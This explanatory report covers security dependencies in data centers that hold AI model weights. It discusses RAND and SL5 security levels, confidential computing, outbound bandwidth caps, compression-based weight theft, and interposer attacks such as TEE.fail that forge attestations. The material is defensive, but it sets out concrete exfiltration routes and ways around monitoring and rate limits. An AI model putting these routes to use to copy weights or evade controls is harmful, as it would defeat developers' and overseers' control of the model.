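# Confidentiality and availability dependencies in data centers that hold AI model weights

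## What a data center holding model weights depends on

A data center is a building or campus that houses networked computers and the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Frontier AI companies train and run their models in data centers that link tens of thousands of specialized chips. All of them depend on other companies to build and operate these facilities. Electric utilities provide the power, telecommunications carriers provide the fiber, chip designers and server makers supply the machines, and contractors maintain the pumps. Some developers also rent the building or the computers from another firm.

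Each of these parties can let the developer down, but the kind of damage differs. A confidentiality dependency is a party or component whose failure or betrayal could help someone copy the model, such as a dishonest technician with access to the server hall. An availability dependency is one whose failure or betrayal could stop or degrade the computing without exposing the model, such as a utility that loses a transmission line.

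### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer adjusts them over weeks or months of computing until the model performs well on its training data. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, explained why the weights deserve more protection than anything else the developer holds. Producing them takes training data, research and computing, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the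 layout of the network that uses the weights, but may be able to infer it from their structure.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model's weights. It keeps the original and can go on using it, but even one stolen copy permanently ends its power to decide who else can use the model. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts on its own servers, but not on the thief's. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the same loss of control for weights that developers release on purpose, because users can run them on their own or rented machines, where misuse is harder to monitor. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta (2023) and Mistral (2024).

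### Three security properties

Security engineers classify harms to information by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and systems can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has altered weights, code or results without authorization. Availability means that authorized users can access the system when they need it. "Sabotage" usually means a deliberate attack on integrity or availability.

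Confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail separately. A thief who copies the weights does not alter them or interrupt anyone's work, so the owner may not notice. Everyone notices a power cut at once, but it leaves the weights as secret as before. A leak is also permanent, unlike an outage. Integrity is harder to separate from confidentiality, because an attacker who can rewrite the software on a server may then use it to read the weights.

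The trusted computing base is everything (hardware, firmware, software, people) that must behave correctly for the weights to stay secret. "Trusted" here means that the owner has to rely on these parts, whether or not there is good reason to, so designers try to keep the base small. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can shut other software out of their memory. This protection depends on a secure mode of the server's main processor, so that processor is part of the trusted computing base. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the AI chip itself provides the protection, and the main processor is left out of the base.

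### From the grid to the chip

A utility or transmission company owns the high-voltage lines that bring power to the site. A grid operator balances the regional system, and its rules affect when a large new customer can connect and how much power it may draw. A substation at the edge of the campus lowers the voltage. The utility often owns it, though very large customers sometimes build their own. Downstream of the substation, the site has switchgear, batteries that carry the load for a few minutes, and diesel or gas generators for longer outages. The manufacturers of this equipment commonly send their own engineers to service it.

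Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat. In densely packed racks of AI chips, coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to a second loop of water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. Specialist firms supply the pumps, plates and chillers, and a water utility may top up the loop. The systems that control power, cooling, fire protection and doors are called operational technology (OT). The manufacturers of these systems or a maintenance contractor may be able to connect to them remotely.

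Fiber-optic cables also enter the building, usually by two or more separate routes so that digging in one place cannot cut the site off. Carriers own most of these cables, though some large companies have their own. The cables now carry more than traffic between the model and its users. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) described how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber so that they can train one model together.

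The halls beyond the entrance rooms hold rows of racks. The operator, the organization that runs the facility or cluster day to day, decides who can enter them. It may be the AI developer, a cloud company, or a colocation provider, which rents space, power and cooling to customers with their own servers. Guards, electricians, cleaners and repair technicians also work there, often for contractors.

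Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center's computers into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. The computing zone holds the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Nvidia's graphics processors are a familiar example, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. The manufacturer packages each accelerator with fast memory, which holds the model's weights while the chip calculates, ordinarily as plaintext (unencrypted data). Short links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks. The zone also contains host processors, general-purpose chips that run the operating system and pass work to the accelerators. They usually come from a different company than the accelerators.

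Storage systems keep the weights when no accelerator is using them. They also keep checkpoints, which are snapshots that let an interrupted training run resume. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the weights from when it was saved. In the outward-facing access zone, a gateway receives users' requests and returns the model's answers, and other machines move data in and out.

The management zone belongs to the management plane, the systems and networks administrators use to configure, restart, update and monitor servers. Each server's motherboard has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that accepts their commands even when the server's operating system is off. Guo and Tomlinson note that a BMC can change how a server starts and replace the server's firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. The server maker generally supplies the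 BMC with the machine, but the BMC's code may come from another firm.

### RAND's framework and its scope

Much of the vocabulary for protecting this equipment comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. Most are known to have been used in real attacks. For a few, RAND relied on experts who judged them likely to emerge or who described undisclosed operations.

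The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary digital intrusion: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defenses, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model enough to imitate it. The other four are more difficult forms of access to data and networks (for example, through wiretaps or faint signals from equipment), unauthorized physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

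RAND then defined five classes of attacker by their resources, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It also defined five security levels, each describing the protection that should stop the corresponding class of attacker.

| Security level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts |
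| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company. Eight vectors scored as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the two stronger ones. These scores deserve some caution because, although the experts largely agreed about digital intrusion, they disagreed widely about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and eavesdropping, the categories that would involve most of a facility's outside parties. They also disagreed about remedies. Some thought the SL3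 measures were sufficient against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an SL5-class attacker. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

RAND considered only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. Its list of attacks includes wiretaps, armed break-ins and even a military takeover, but not cutting a cable, blacking out a substation or poisoning training data. RAND acknowledged that integrity and availability matter but excluded them. A planner therefore cannot use the list to judge whether a supplier missing from it could shut the site down.

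The framework also covers more than computers. At SL3, RAND asks the organization to monitor and secure its full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners". This includes cooling equipment even though the framework deals only with theft.

### Where later documents draw the line

Later work aims to prevent more than theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national program to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The European standards body ETSI has published a specification for AI computing platforms that covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The specification also covers traceability, which means keeping verifiable records of how a model was made.

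The SL5 standard covers the building in the most detail. The non-profit SL5 Task Force publishes it and works with AI companies, data center providers and government specialists to make SL5, the highest security level, achievable by 2028 or 2029. In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the weights, research, software, inputs and outputs. Version 0.1 (March 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including buildings.

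For those buildings, the standard adopts parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Which parts apply depends on whether the developer is concerned only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, AI systems acting on their own, and theft of research ideas. This distinction is close to the one between confidentiality and the other two properties, but stealing research ideas is a breach of confidentiality too. The chapter on facilities does not identify which construction rules a developer could drop if it were concerned only about theft of the weights. A later copy of the standard, dated June 4, 2026, keeps the same objectives and the same condition for which parts of ICD 705 apply.

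NIST divides the subject differently. Its draft Special Publication 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers the computing environment, meaning the four zones. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology behind power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort, although it mentions attacks on power and cooling as a cause of lost service and has short sections on supply chains and insiders. NIST released the draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. In late August, the draft's publication page on NIST's site listed no newer version. The program for a July 2026 workshop, announced in NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, included construction, power, operational technology, supply chain and personnel.

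NIST's division is a sensible way to share work among specialists, but it sorts by field of expertise rather than by what an attacker could gain. It puts supply chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders in the same category as chillers, even though RAND lists both as ways to steal model weights.

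## How to tell whether a dependency can expose the weights

Knowing a supplier's line of business is not enough to judge whether a thief could use it to copy the weights. A planner has to find out what the supplier can reach, and four questions do most of that work:

1. Can the party or component read the weights as plaintext?
2. Can it obtain the keys that decrypt them?
3. Can it change code that handles the plaintext weights or the keys?
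4. Does it have a way to carry the result out?

A dependency can expose the weights if it has a way out and at least one of the other three abilities. A thief who gets only the keys also needs a copy of the encrypted weights. A thief who can change the code may be able to make a server release the weights or the keys.

These abilities can be split among several parties. A carrier that records encrypted traffic cannot read it, and an administrator who learns a key may have no way to move terabytes, but together they can obtain the model. Assessors therefore need to ask the questions about likely combinations as well as about each supplier alone, especially if the attacker has the 1,000 experts and $1 billion that the SL5 standard assumes.

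### The path of the weights and keys

Whether a dependency can expose the weights depends on where they exist as plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design guide, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), describes how to keep the weights encrypted for most of their path. This design relies on confidential computing, hardware features that isolate and encrypt data in use so that the machine's administrator cannot read it. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

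After training, the developer encrypts the weights and stores them, often in object storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as the backbone of AI data centers. Servers may also keep copies on their local disks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to store the ciphertext with less protection than the plaintext, since nobody can read it without the key. The weak point is any unencrypted copy. Training normally takes place outside a TEE, so an unencrypted original exists until someone destroys it, and a careless backup can expose the weights despite the encryption. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

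Usually, the developer encrypts the weights with one key and then encrypts that key with a second one, kept in a key-management server. When a machine needs the model, its trusted execution environment (TEE) sends the server an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which firmware and software it is running. The attestation includes a temporary public key. If the server accepts the attestation, it decrypts the first key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that TEE can decrypt the reply, so anyone who intercepts it on the network gets only ciphertext.

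If a key-management server holds the key, a thief can decrypt the weights by gaining permission to use the key, without ever knowing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that keeps both its encrypted weights and its keys with one cloud provider. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there could grant itself the right to decrypt. The developer can remove that risk by running the key-management server on its own machine, but it must then build the server well and check attestations correctly. The server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves the TEE. According to the guide, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand that the server run inside the TEE, although some current TEEs make this hard to build.

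The encrypted weights next reach the server's host memory. Without confidential computing, the host processor decrypts them there, and anyone who controls the operating system can read them. With confidential computing, there are two good options: a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, or the accelerator alone can hold the key while the host passes along data it cannot read. Some accelerators lack these features, so the host has to send them plaintext over the server's internal connections, which is not completely secure, according to the guide.

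Weights in accelerator memory have to be decrypted at some point, because the chip needs the actual numbers to calculate with and methods for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. Protecting the weights there means blocking all other access to the memory, including by switching off debugging features that could dump its contents. A large model is spread over many accelerators, so the links between them also need protection. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware encryption on those links and a key store on the accelerator that the host cannot reach.

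They also require the accelerator to reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. The firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who could rewrite it could turn them off. This rule prevents the host, the BMC and the site's administrators from changing the firmware, but the manufacturer controls the signing key and can still change it at every site that uses its chips.

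Attestation has a similar gap. It can prove that a TEE is running the expected program, but that program may contain malicious code. Attackers who compromise the computers on which the developer builds it can add code that leaks the weights after a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that several parties independently build the program from the same source code and compare the results. Even a program without malicious code may not be safe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could combine individually authorized operations in a way that leaks data.

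### How long the copying takes

A channel out of the data center is useful to a thief only if it can carry the weights fast enough. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the rate at which they leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. A thief may compress the weights before sending them, so the table includes a copy compressed to one bit per parameter.

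| Outbound rate | Full weights | Weights at one bit per parameter | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 10 seconds | About 3 nanoseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | About 93 days | About 12 days | About a quarter of a millisecond |
| 1,000 bit/s | About 250 years | About 32 years | About a quarter of a second |

Over a 100 Gbit/s connection, nobody will notice the theft of the weights in time to stop it. A 1,000 bit/s connection is too slow for stealing the weights in practice, but an attacker can still use it to steal the key almost at once.

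*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, uses similar arithmetic to argue for tolerating small leaks. Moving a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bit/s would take more than three years, and the defenses become much cheaper if they do not have to stop every bit. This is a good argument for the weights themselves, but a 256-bit key would leak through the same channel in about a twentieth of a second.

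A stolen key exposes the weights only if the thief also gets the ciphertext, which is as large as the weights. If the ciphertext has always stayed in a well-guarded building, the thief still has to move a terabyte out of the building. But a developer that follows the usual advice may keep the ciphertext in ordinary cloud storage, where a thief can download it at full speed. Changing the key afterwards protects only new copies, because a thief who already has the old ciphertext can still decrypt it with the old key.

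### Capping what leaves the building

The same arithmetic gives the developer a defense. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes through the network, however they got in and whatever method they used.

Thiergart and colleagues base the SL5 standard's protection against weight theft on limiting how fast data can leave an isolated network, the Weight Enclave. The enclave sits within a single facility and contains every system that needs direct access to the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, which should make theft take unacceptably long even if nobody detects it. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model also belong inside the enclave, and the developer can reduce the data that has to cross the boundary, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.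 Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. This rules out the usual way of training one model across several sites, which relies on heavy traffic between them.

The standard does not set a numerical limit. It leaves each organization to set one based on its model size and attacker, and lists specific thresholds among its open questions. Anthropic also gave no number when it described its "preliminary" outbound limits in May 2025. It called them more experimental than its other new controls and expected to lower the permitted rates over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult. It added that keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection might eventually be necessary. The limits were part of a set of measures whose scope excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders, so they are not evidence that a cap works against the SL5 class.

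A participant in the online discussion *Did you consider using hypervisors with guest OSes* pointed out that a simple processor can enforce a hardware cap, which makes strong claims about its behavior easier to defend than claims about a modern operating system. The device does become part of the trusted computing base, though. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that rate limits work only if they apply to all output connections of every place that stores the weights. A tight cap on the main fiber link achieves little if the management network has its own internet connection or a backup is stored in another company's cloud.

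A popular public service is a harder case, because its ordinary output may be larger than the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That is about 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the table. Thiergart and colleagues say that their cap assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and that other controls must take over where this is false. The assumption is more plausible in their main use case, a laboratory that runs its model internally to automate AI research.

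Developers can shrink the model's output, since text compresses very well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only short, bit-limited answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full response outside the protected area. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software would make such sites unsuitable for many uses.

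### Compression, partial copies and patience

Brown and colleagues claim that a thief could compress a model by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting a theft from months to days, and repair most of the damage later with further training. These factors assume 16 bits per parameter, so they would be half as large for a model already stored at eight bits. The main experiments compressed and restored two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model lost hardly any accuracy on a standard knowledge test when compressed to a little over one bit per parameter. The larger lost almost a third of its score at about 1.5 bits, though it also received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues base their case for far stronger compression on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and did not fully evaluate how that model performed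 afterwards.

A developer would still be unwise to assume that compression fails when setting a cap. At 1 Mbit/s, compression cuts the theft from about 93 days to 12. How much that helps the thief depends on the chance of detection. If the defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 percent daily chance, the 93-day theft succeeds about 39 percent of the time and the 12-day theft about 89 percent. Brown and colleagues assume a daily chance of only 0.1 percent, at which even the 93-day theft would succeed about 91 percent of the time. A cap of 1 Mbit/s therefore needs good monitoring as well. At 1,000 bit/s, even the compressed copy takes about 32 years to steal, so the defenders can be much less alert.

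Partial copies are probably worth much less than complete ones, as Brown and colleagues assume, but a thief can assemble a complete copy from parts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. If the developer limited each server to 1 Mbit/s but set no limit for the site, the attacker could extract the full terabyte in about 13 minutes, so the limit has to apply to the site's total outbound traffic. Brown and colleagues also examined a defense that keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that parts stolen on different days no longer fit together. They found that an attacker could easily recover a single layer, but that recovering the whole model was much harder.

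A patient thief may hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers, and a cap on outgoing data can't by itself separate stolen data from legitimate traffic. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, trusted server that checks whether the model would have produced each answer given the same random seed. In their test with a 30-billion-parameter model, this reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

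Rinberg and colleagues also argue that a theft lasting months or years may yield a model that is no longer valuable. This is convincing if the thief is a competitor trying to keep up with the frontier. But someone who wants help with a weapon may be content with an old model if it was capable enough when the theft began.

Even a very tight bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. RAND (2024) notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a later RAND report makes the same point about algorithmic insights, which can leak through conversations or a visible screen. Keys are also small, so they need protection that does not depend on limiting bandwidth.

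### Four dependencies at a well-configured site

Suppose a site encrypts the weights everywhere outside the accelerators, and the accelerators protect their own memory and firmware. Suppose also that the key-management server releases keys only to machines that pass attestation, and that the operator caps all network exits. At such a site, a server technician, a BMC, a fiber carrier and an electric utility would score as follows.

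| Dependency | Reads plaintext? | Gets keys? | Changes relevant code? | Has a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server technician | No | No | Only by defeating the chip's tamper protection | Yes, by hand |
| BMC | No | No | No, since host code handles only ciphertext | Yes, but capped |
| Fiber carrier | No | No | No | Yes, for ciphertext |
| Electric utility | No | No | No | At most, faint signals in the power draw |

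All four are availability dependencies here, but small changes to the site can turn one into a confidentiality dependency. For example, a technician who steals a failed drive from this site gets only ciphertext, but could get the model if the site kept plaintext checkpoints on local disks. The bandwidth cap would not prevent this, because a terabyte fits on one small drive. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to its weights, but such a rule protects only the copies that people reach through the approval system. Technicians can also open a running server, so the "no" under plaintext holds only as long as the hardware withstands physical attacks on encrypted memory.

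A BMC may be able to expose the weights if the host handles them in plaintext, because it can replace the firmware that starts the host. Attestation may prevent this. If it covers the altered firmware, the key-management server will not release the key, and the attacker causes an outage instead of a theft. If attestation does not cover the altered firmware, or the host decrypts the weights without attestation, whoever controls the BMC may be able to read them. The attacker can then send the weights out over the management network, which a cap on the main link does not limit.

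A fiber carrier can copy everything that passes through its cables, but it gets only ciphertext if the developer encrypts the traffic at both ends and keeps the keys. Some companies may treat a leased private line as secure and send checkpoints over it unencrypted, which lets the carrier read the weights. Others may let the carrier supply and manage the encryption equipment, in which case it may control the keys. The SL5 standard requires links between sites to use two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this would protect a long-distance link against a state.

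The electric utility is the clearest availability dependency of the four, as long as its equipment stops at the substation. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, attackers can sometimes infer encryption keys by measuring the power a device draws or the signals it emits. But metering a whole campus is very different from measuring one chip up close, and the key would be useless without the ciphertext. IAPS also warns that attackers could tamper with power and cooling equipment before it is installed. Where that equipment connects matters more than who made it. A power contractor whose monitoring device shares a network with the BMCs may be a greater danger to the weights than a carrier that handles all traffic leaving the site but sees only ciphertext.

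## People with physical access to the servers

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Technicians have the best opportunity to do this, but the landlord's staff, equipment makers' engineers, guards and cleaners also come close to the machines. Construction crews do too, since they may still be fitting out one hall while another is already running.

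### Who can enter and what they can touch

Aligned Data Centers' *Consolidated Operational Runbook* contains the access rules of one colocation provider. Customers decide which of their own employees get badges. Contractors need approval from the site's managers and sometimes from the customer. Visitors need an escort at all times, but a customer may act as the escort in any area it is allowed to enter.

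| Group | What they can normally touch | Main conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's technicians | Servers, drives, cables and ports in the customer's space | A photo badge and a place on the customer's access list |
| The landlord's technicians and guards | Power, cooling, fire and door systems, and the customer's space in an emergency | The customer must give them a way in |
| Equipment makers' engineers | The machine they have come to service | Prior approval, and in some cases an escort |
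| Cleaners | Floors, and rubbish that customers leave outside their space | Approved vacuum cleaners, and labels on anything to throw away |
| Construction and cabling crews | Walls, cable trays and electrical distribution | An approved step-by-step plan, and temporary closure of wall openings every evening |

Each employer, including a cleaning company, screens its own staff. The checks cover criminal records, work history, education, serious debts and watch lists, and the employer repeats them every two years. The employer also decides whether anything it finds matters for the job, and certifies the checks only if Aligned asks.

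The rules are mainly meant to prevent outages. Their stated goal is zero unplanned outages, and their examples of serious mistakes include causing a short circuit, accidentally pulling a loose cable and bumping a valve. Guards may search the bags people bring in, but customers may plug laptops and diagnostic equipment into their own racks. These rules are reasonable for a landlord that promises uptime, but they would be a weak defense against a spy, who would probably have a clean record and a valid badge and would try not to cause an outage.

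Aligned Data Centers lets customers install their own locks and cameras, but its operations and security staff must have digital access or a physical key for emergencies. If someone could expose the weights with a few minutes at the racks, the weights' confidentiality depends on those staff, however good the customer's locks are.

### Drives, ports, implants and discarded parts

Encrypting stored data, known as encryption at rest, protects both stolen and discarded drives, as long as the key is not on the same machine. If the operator encrypted everything from the first write, destroying the key is enough, even for a broken drive that may be impossible to wipe. Aligned Data Centers does not shred sensitive materials as part of its normal service, so customers should not assume that their landlord destroys what they throw away.

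Memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so a retired accelerator is unlikely to contain weights. It may still contain the manufacturer's built-in identity key, which authenticates the chip. The operator should therefore remove retired accelerators from the list of machines that may receive the model's decryption key.

A thief who plugs a portable drive into a running server also needs software on the server that will copy the weights to the drive. That usually requires an administrator's login or a way to start the server with a different operating system. Some ports let a device read the host's memory without going through the operating system. Servers have hardware that can restrict such reads, but someone has to configure it. A thief using either method gets only encrypted weights if the host never handles them unencrypted.

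An implant is a small device hidden in equipment to record or alter data. An attacker can plant one without entering the hall. At Aligned Data Centers, a delivery goes into shared storage if the customer is not there to receive it, and the customer has two business days to collect it. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. To get data out of an implant, the attacker must either have it transmit the data or have someone collect the device.

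### How confidential computing protects a running server

Encryption at rest stops helping once a server loads the weights and decrypts them. Confidential computing is supposed to cover this stage. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how it works on a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia accelerators:

1. **Isolation.** The developer's software runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) prevent the host's operating system and its hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, from reading or altering it.
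2. **Memory encryption.** The processor encrypts what the virtual machine writes to the server's memory, using keys that the hypervisor never has.
3. **Extension to the accelerator.** The accelerator starts in a confidential mode, in which it encrypts its traffic with the host processor.
4. **Attestation.** A remote party checks two signed reports, one on the virtual machine and one from the accelerator. The accelerator releases the keys for the session only if both are valid.
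5. **Computation.** The weights cross the encrypted connection, and the accelerator decrypts them and runs the model.

AMD's equivalent of TDX is called SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects part of a single program rather than a whole virtual machine.

The weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips restrict who can read this memory but do not encrypt it, because the chip reads the weights constantly and encryption would slow every read. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell does encrypt its memory, but reports no test of this because no cloud company yet offered the chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* is the later source, and a developer would be safer assuming the weights are unencrypted there. The two papers also disagree about whether Hopper encrypts the links between accelerators, but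 they agree that Blackwell does.

This plaintext is hard to reach because the memory sits inside the same sealed package as the chip. A thief would have to open the package and probe the connections without destroying them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's threat model, its list of the attacks that a product should resist, leaves out such attacks. The host's memory is much easier to reach because it comes on removable modules, and in 2025 three research projects showed that an attacker needs little equipment to exploit this.

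### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Ability to read and write protected memory |
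| WireTap | The server's memory connections | Probably up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Small secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Memory connections, plus control of the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys and other cryptographic keys |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The cost of WireTap is an estimate, because Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a single range of $50 to $1,000 covering both WireTap and Battering RAM, and the low end is the cost of Battering RAM.

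Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The same team broke AMD's protections in 2024 with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to that earlier attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM bypasses them. KU Leuven said data center maintenance staff could carry out the new attack without leaving a trace.

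WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the deterministic memory encryption that Intel and AMD use, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows which values are possible can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. This works well on the small, predictable steps of a cryptographic calculation, from which the attacker can reconstruct a key. It is probably a poor way to read a terabyte of weights, which contain too many unpredictable values.

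In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to DDR5 memory and thus to the newest servers. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attacker must also control the kernel, the core of the operating system, but confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control. A technician without it would need help from an administrator.

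The researchers' most damaging result was extracting the key that an Intel processor uses to prove that it is genuine. They took it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign false attestations for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running workloads outside any trusted execution environment (TEE), by presenting an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

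A key-management server that relies on attestation could therefore give the key to a model's weights to an unprotected machine. If the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage, the thief could get the whole model after tampering with one server for a few minutes. Chuang and colleagues did not try this on a frontier model, and the attack would fail if the thief's machine could not reach the key-management server.

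### The vendors' reply and the fixes so far

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the scope of its protection. Its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not stop them from altering data or replaying old data. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) contradicts this by describing TDX hardware as detecting replay and corruption, which can be right only for attackers who work through software. AMD also considers these physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

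The reply is consistent with how these products work, since server TEEs rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. Confidential computing therefore gives a developer that rents its servers some protection from the server owner's administrators, but much less from anyone who can open the machine.

Intel offers a partial fix, a stronger integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. This mode provides extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses, but the encryption remains deterministic, and TEE.fail worked on fifth-generation Xeons. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

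Some users of TEEs now check where a processor is before they trust it, or are building lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. With such a list, users would reject an attestation forged with a key from a thief's own server. The list is less useful against a dishonest technician at an approved site, who can take the key from a processor that is already on it.

Research published in 2026 also found weaknesses that can be exploited without physical access. *TDXRay* (2026) describes software that lets someone who controls the host trace how a TDX virtual machine uses its memory. The researchers warned Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others in November 2025. In its notice on *TDXRay*, AMD called the techniques already known and outside its own threat model. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites another 2026 paper on using software alone to extract the secret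 from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation keys. Guarding the server room is therefore not enough by itself, because administrators can attack remotely.

### Rooms, escorts and vetting under the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues require every system with network access to the protected models to be in a Red Zone, an area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling and normally no windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors detect anyone who tries to follow someone else in. Motion detectors cover the interior, and guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

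Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielded enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. An implant inside such a rack would have great difficulty transmitting by radio. Someone could still come back to collect the implant, so the standard also restricts who may be alone with the equipment.

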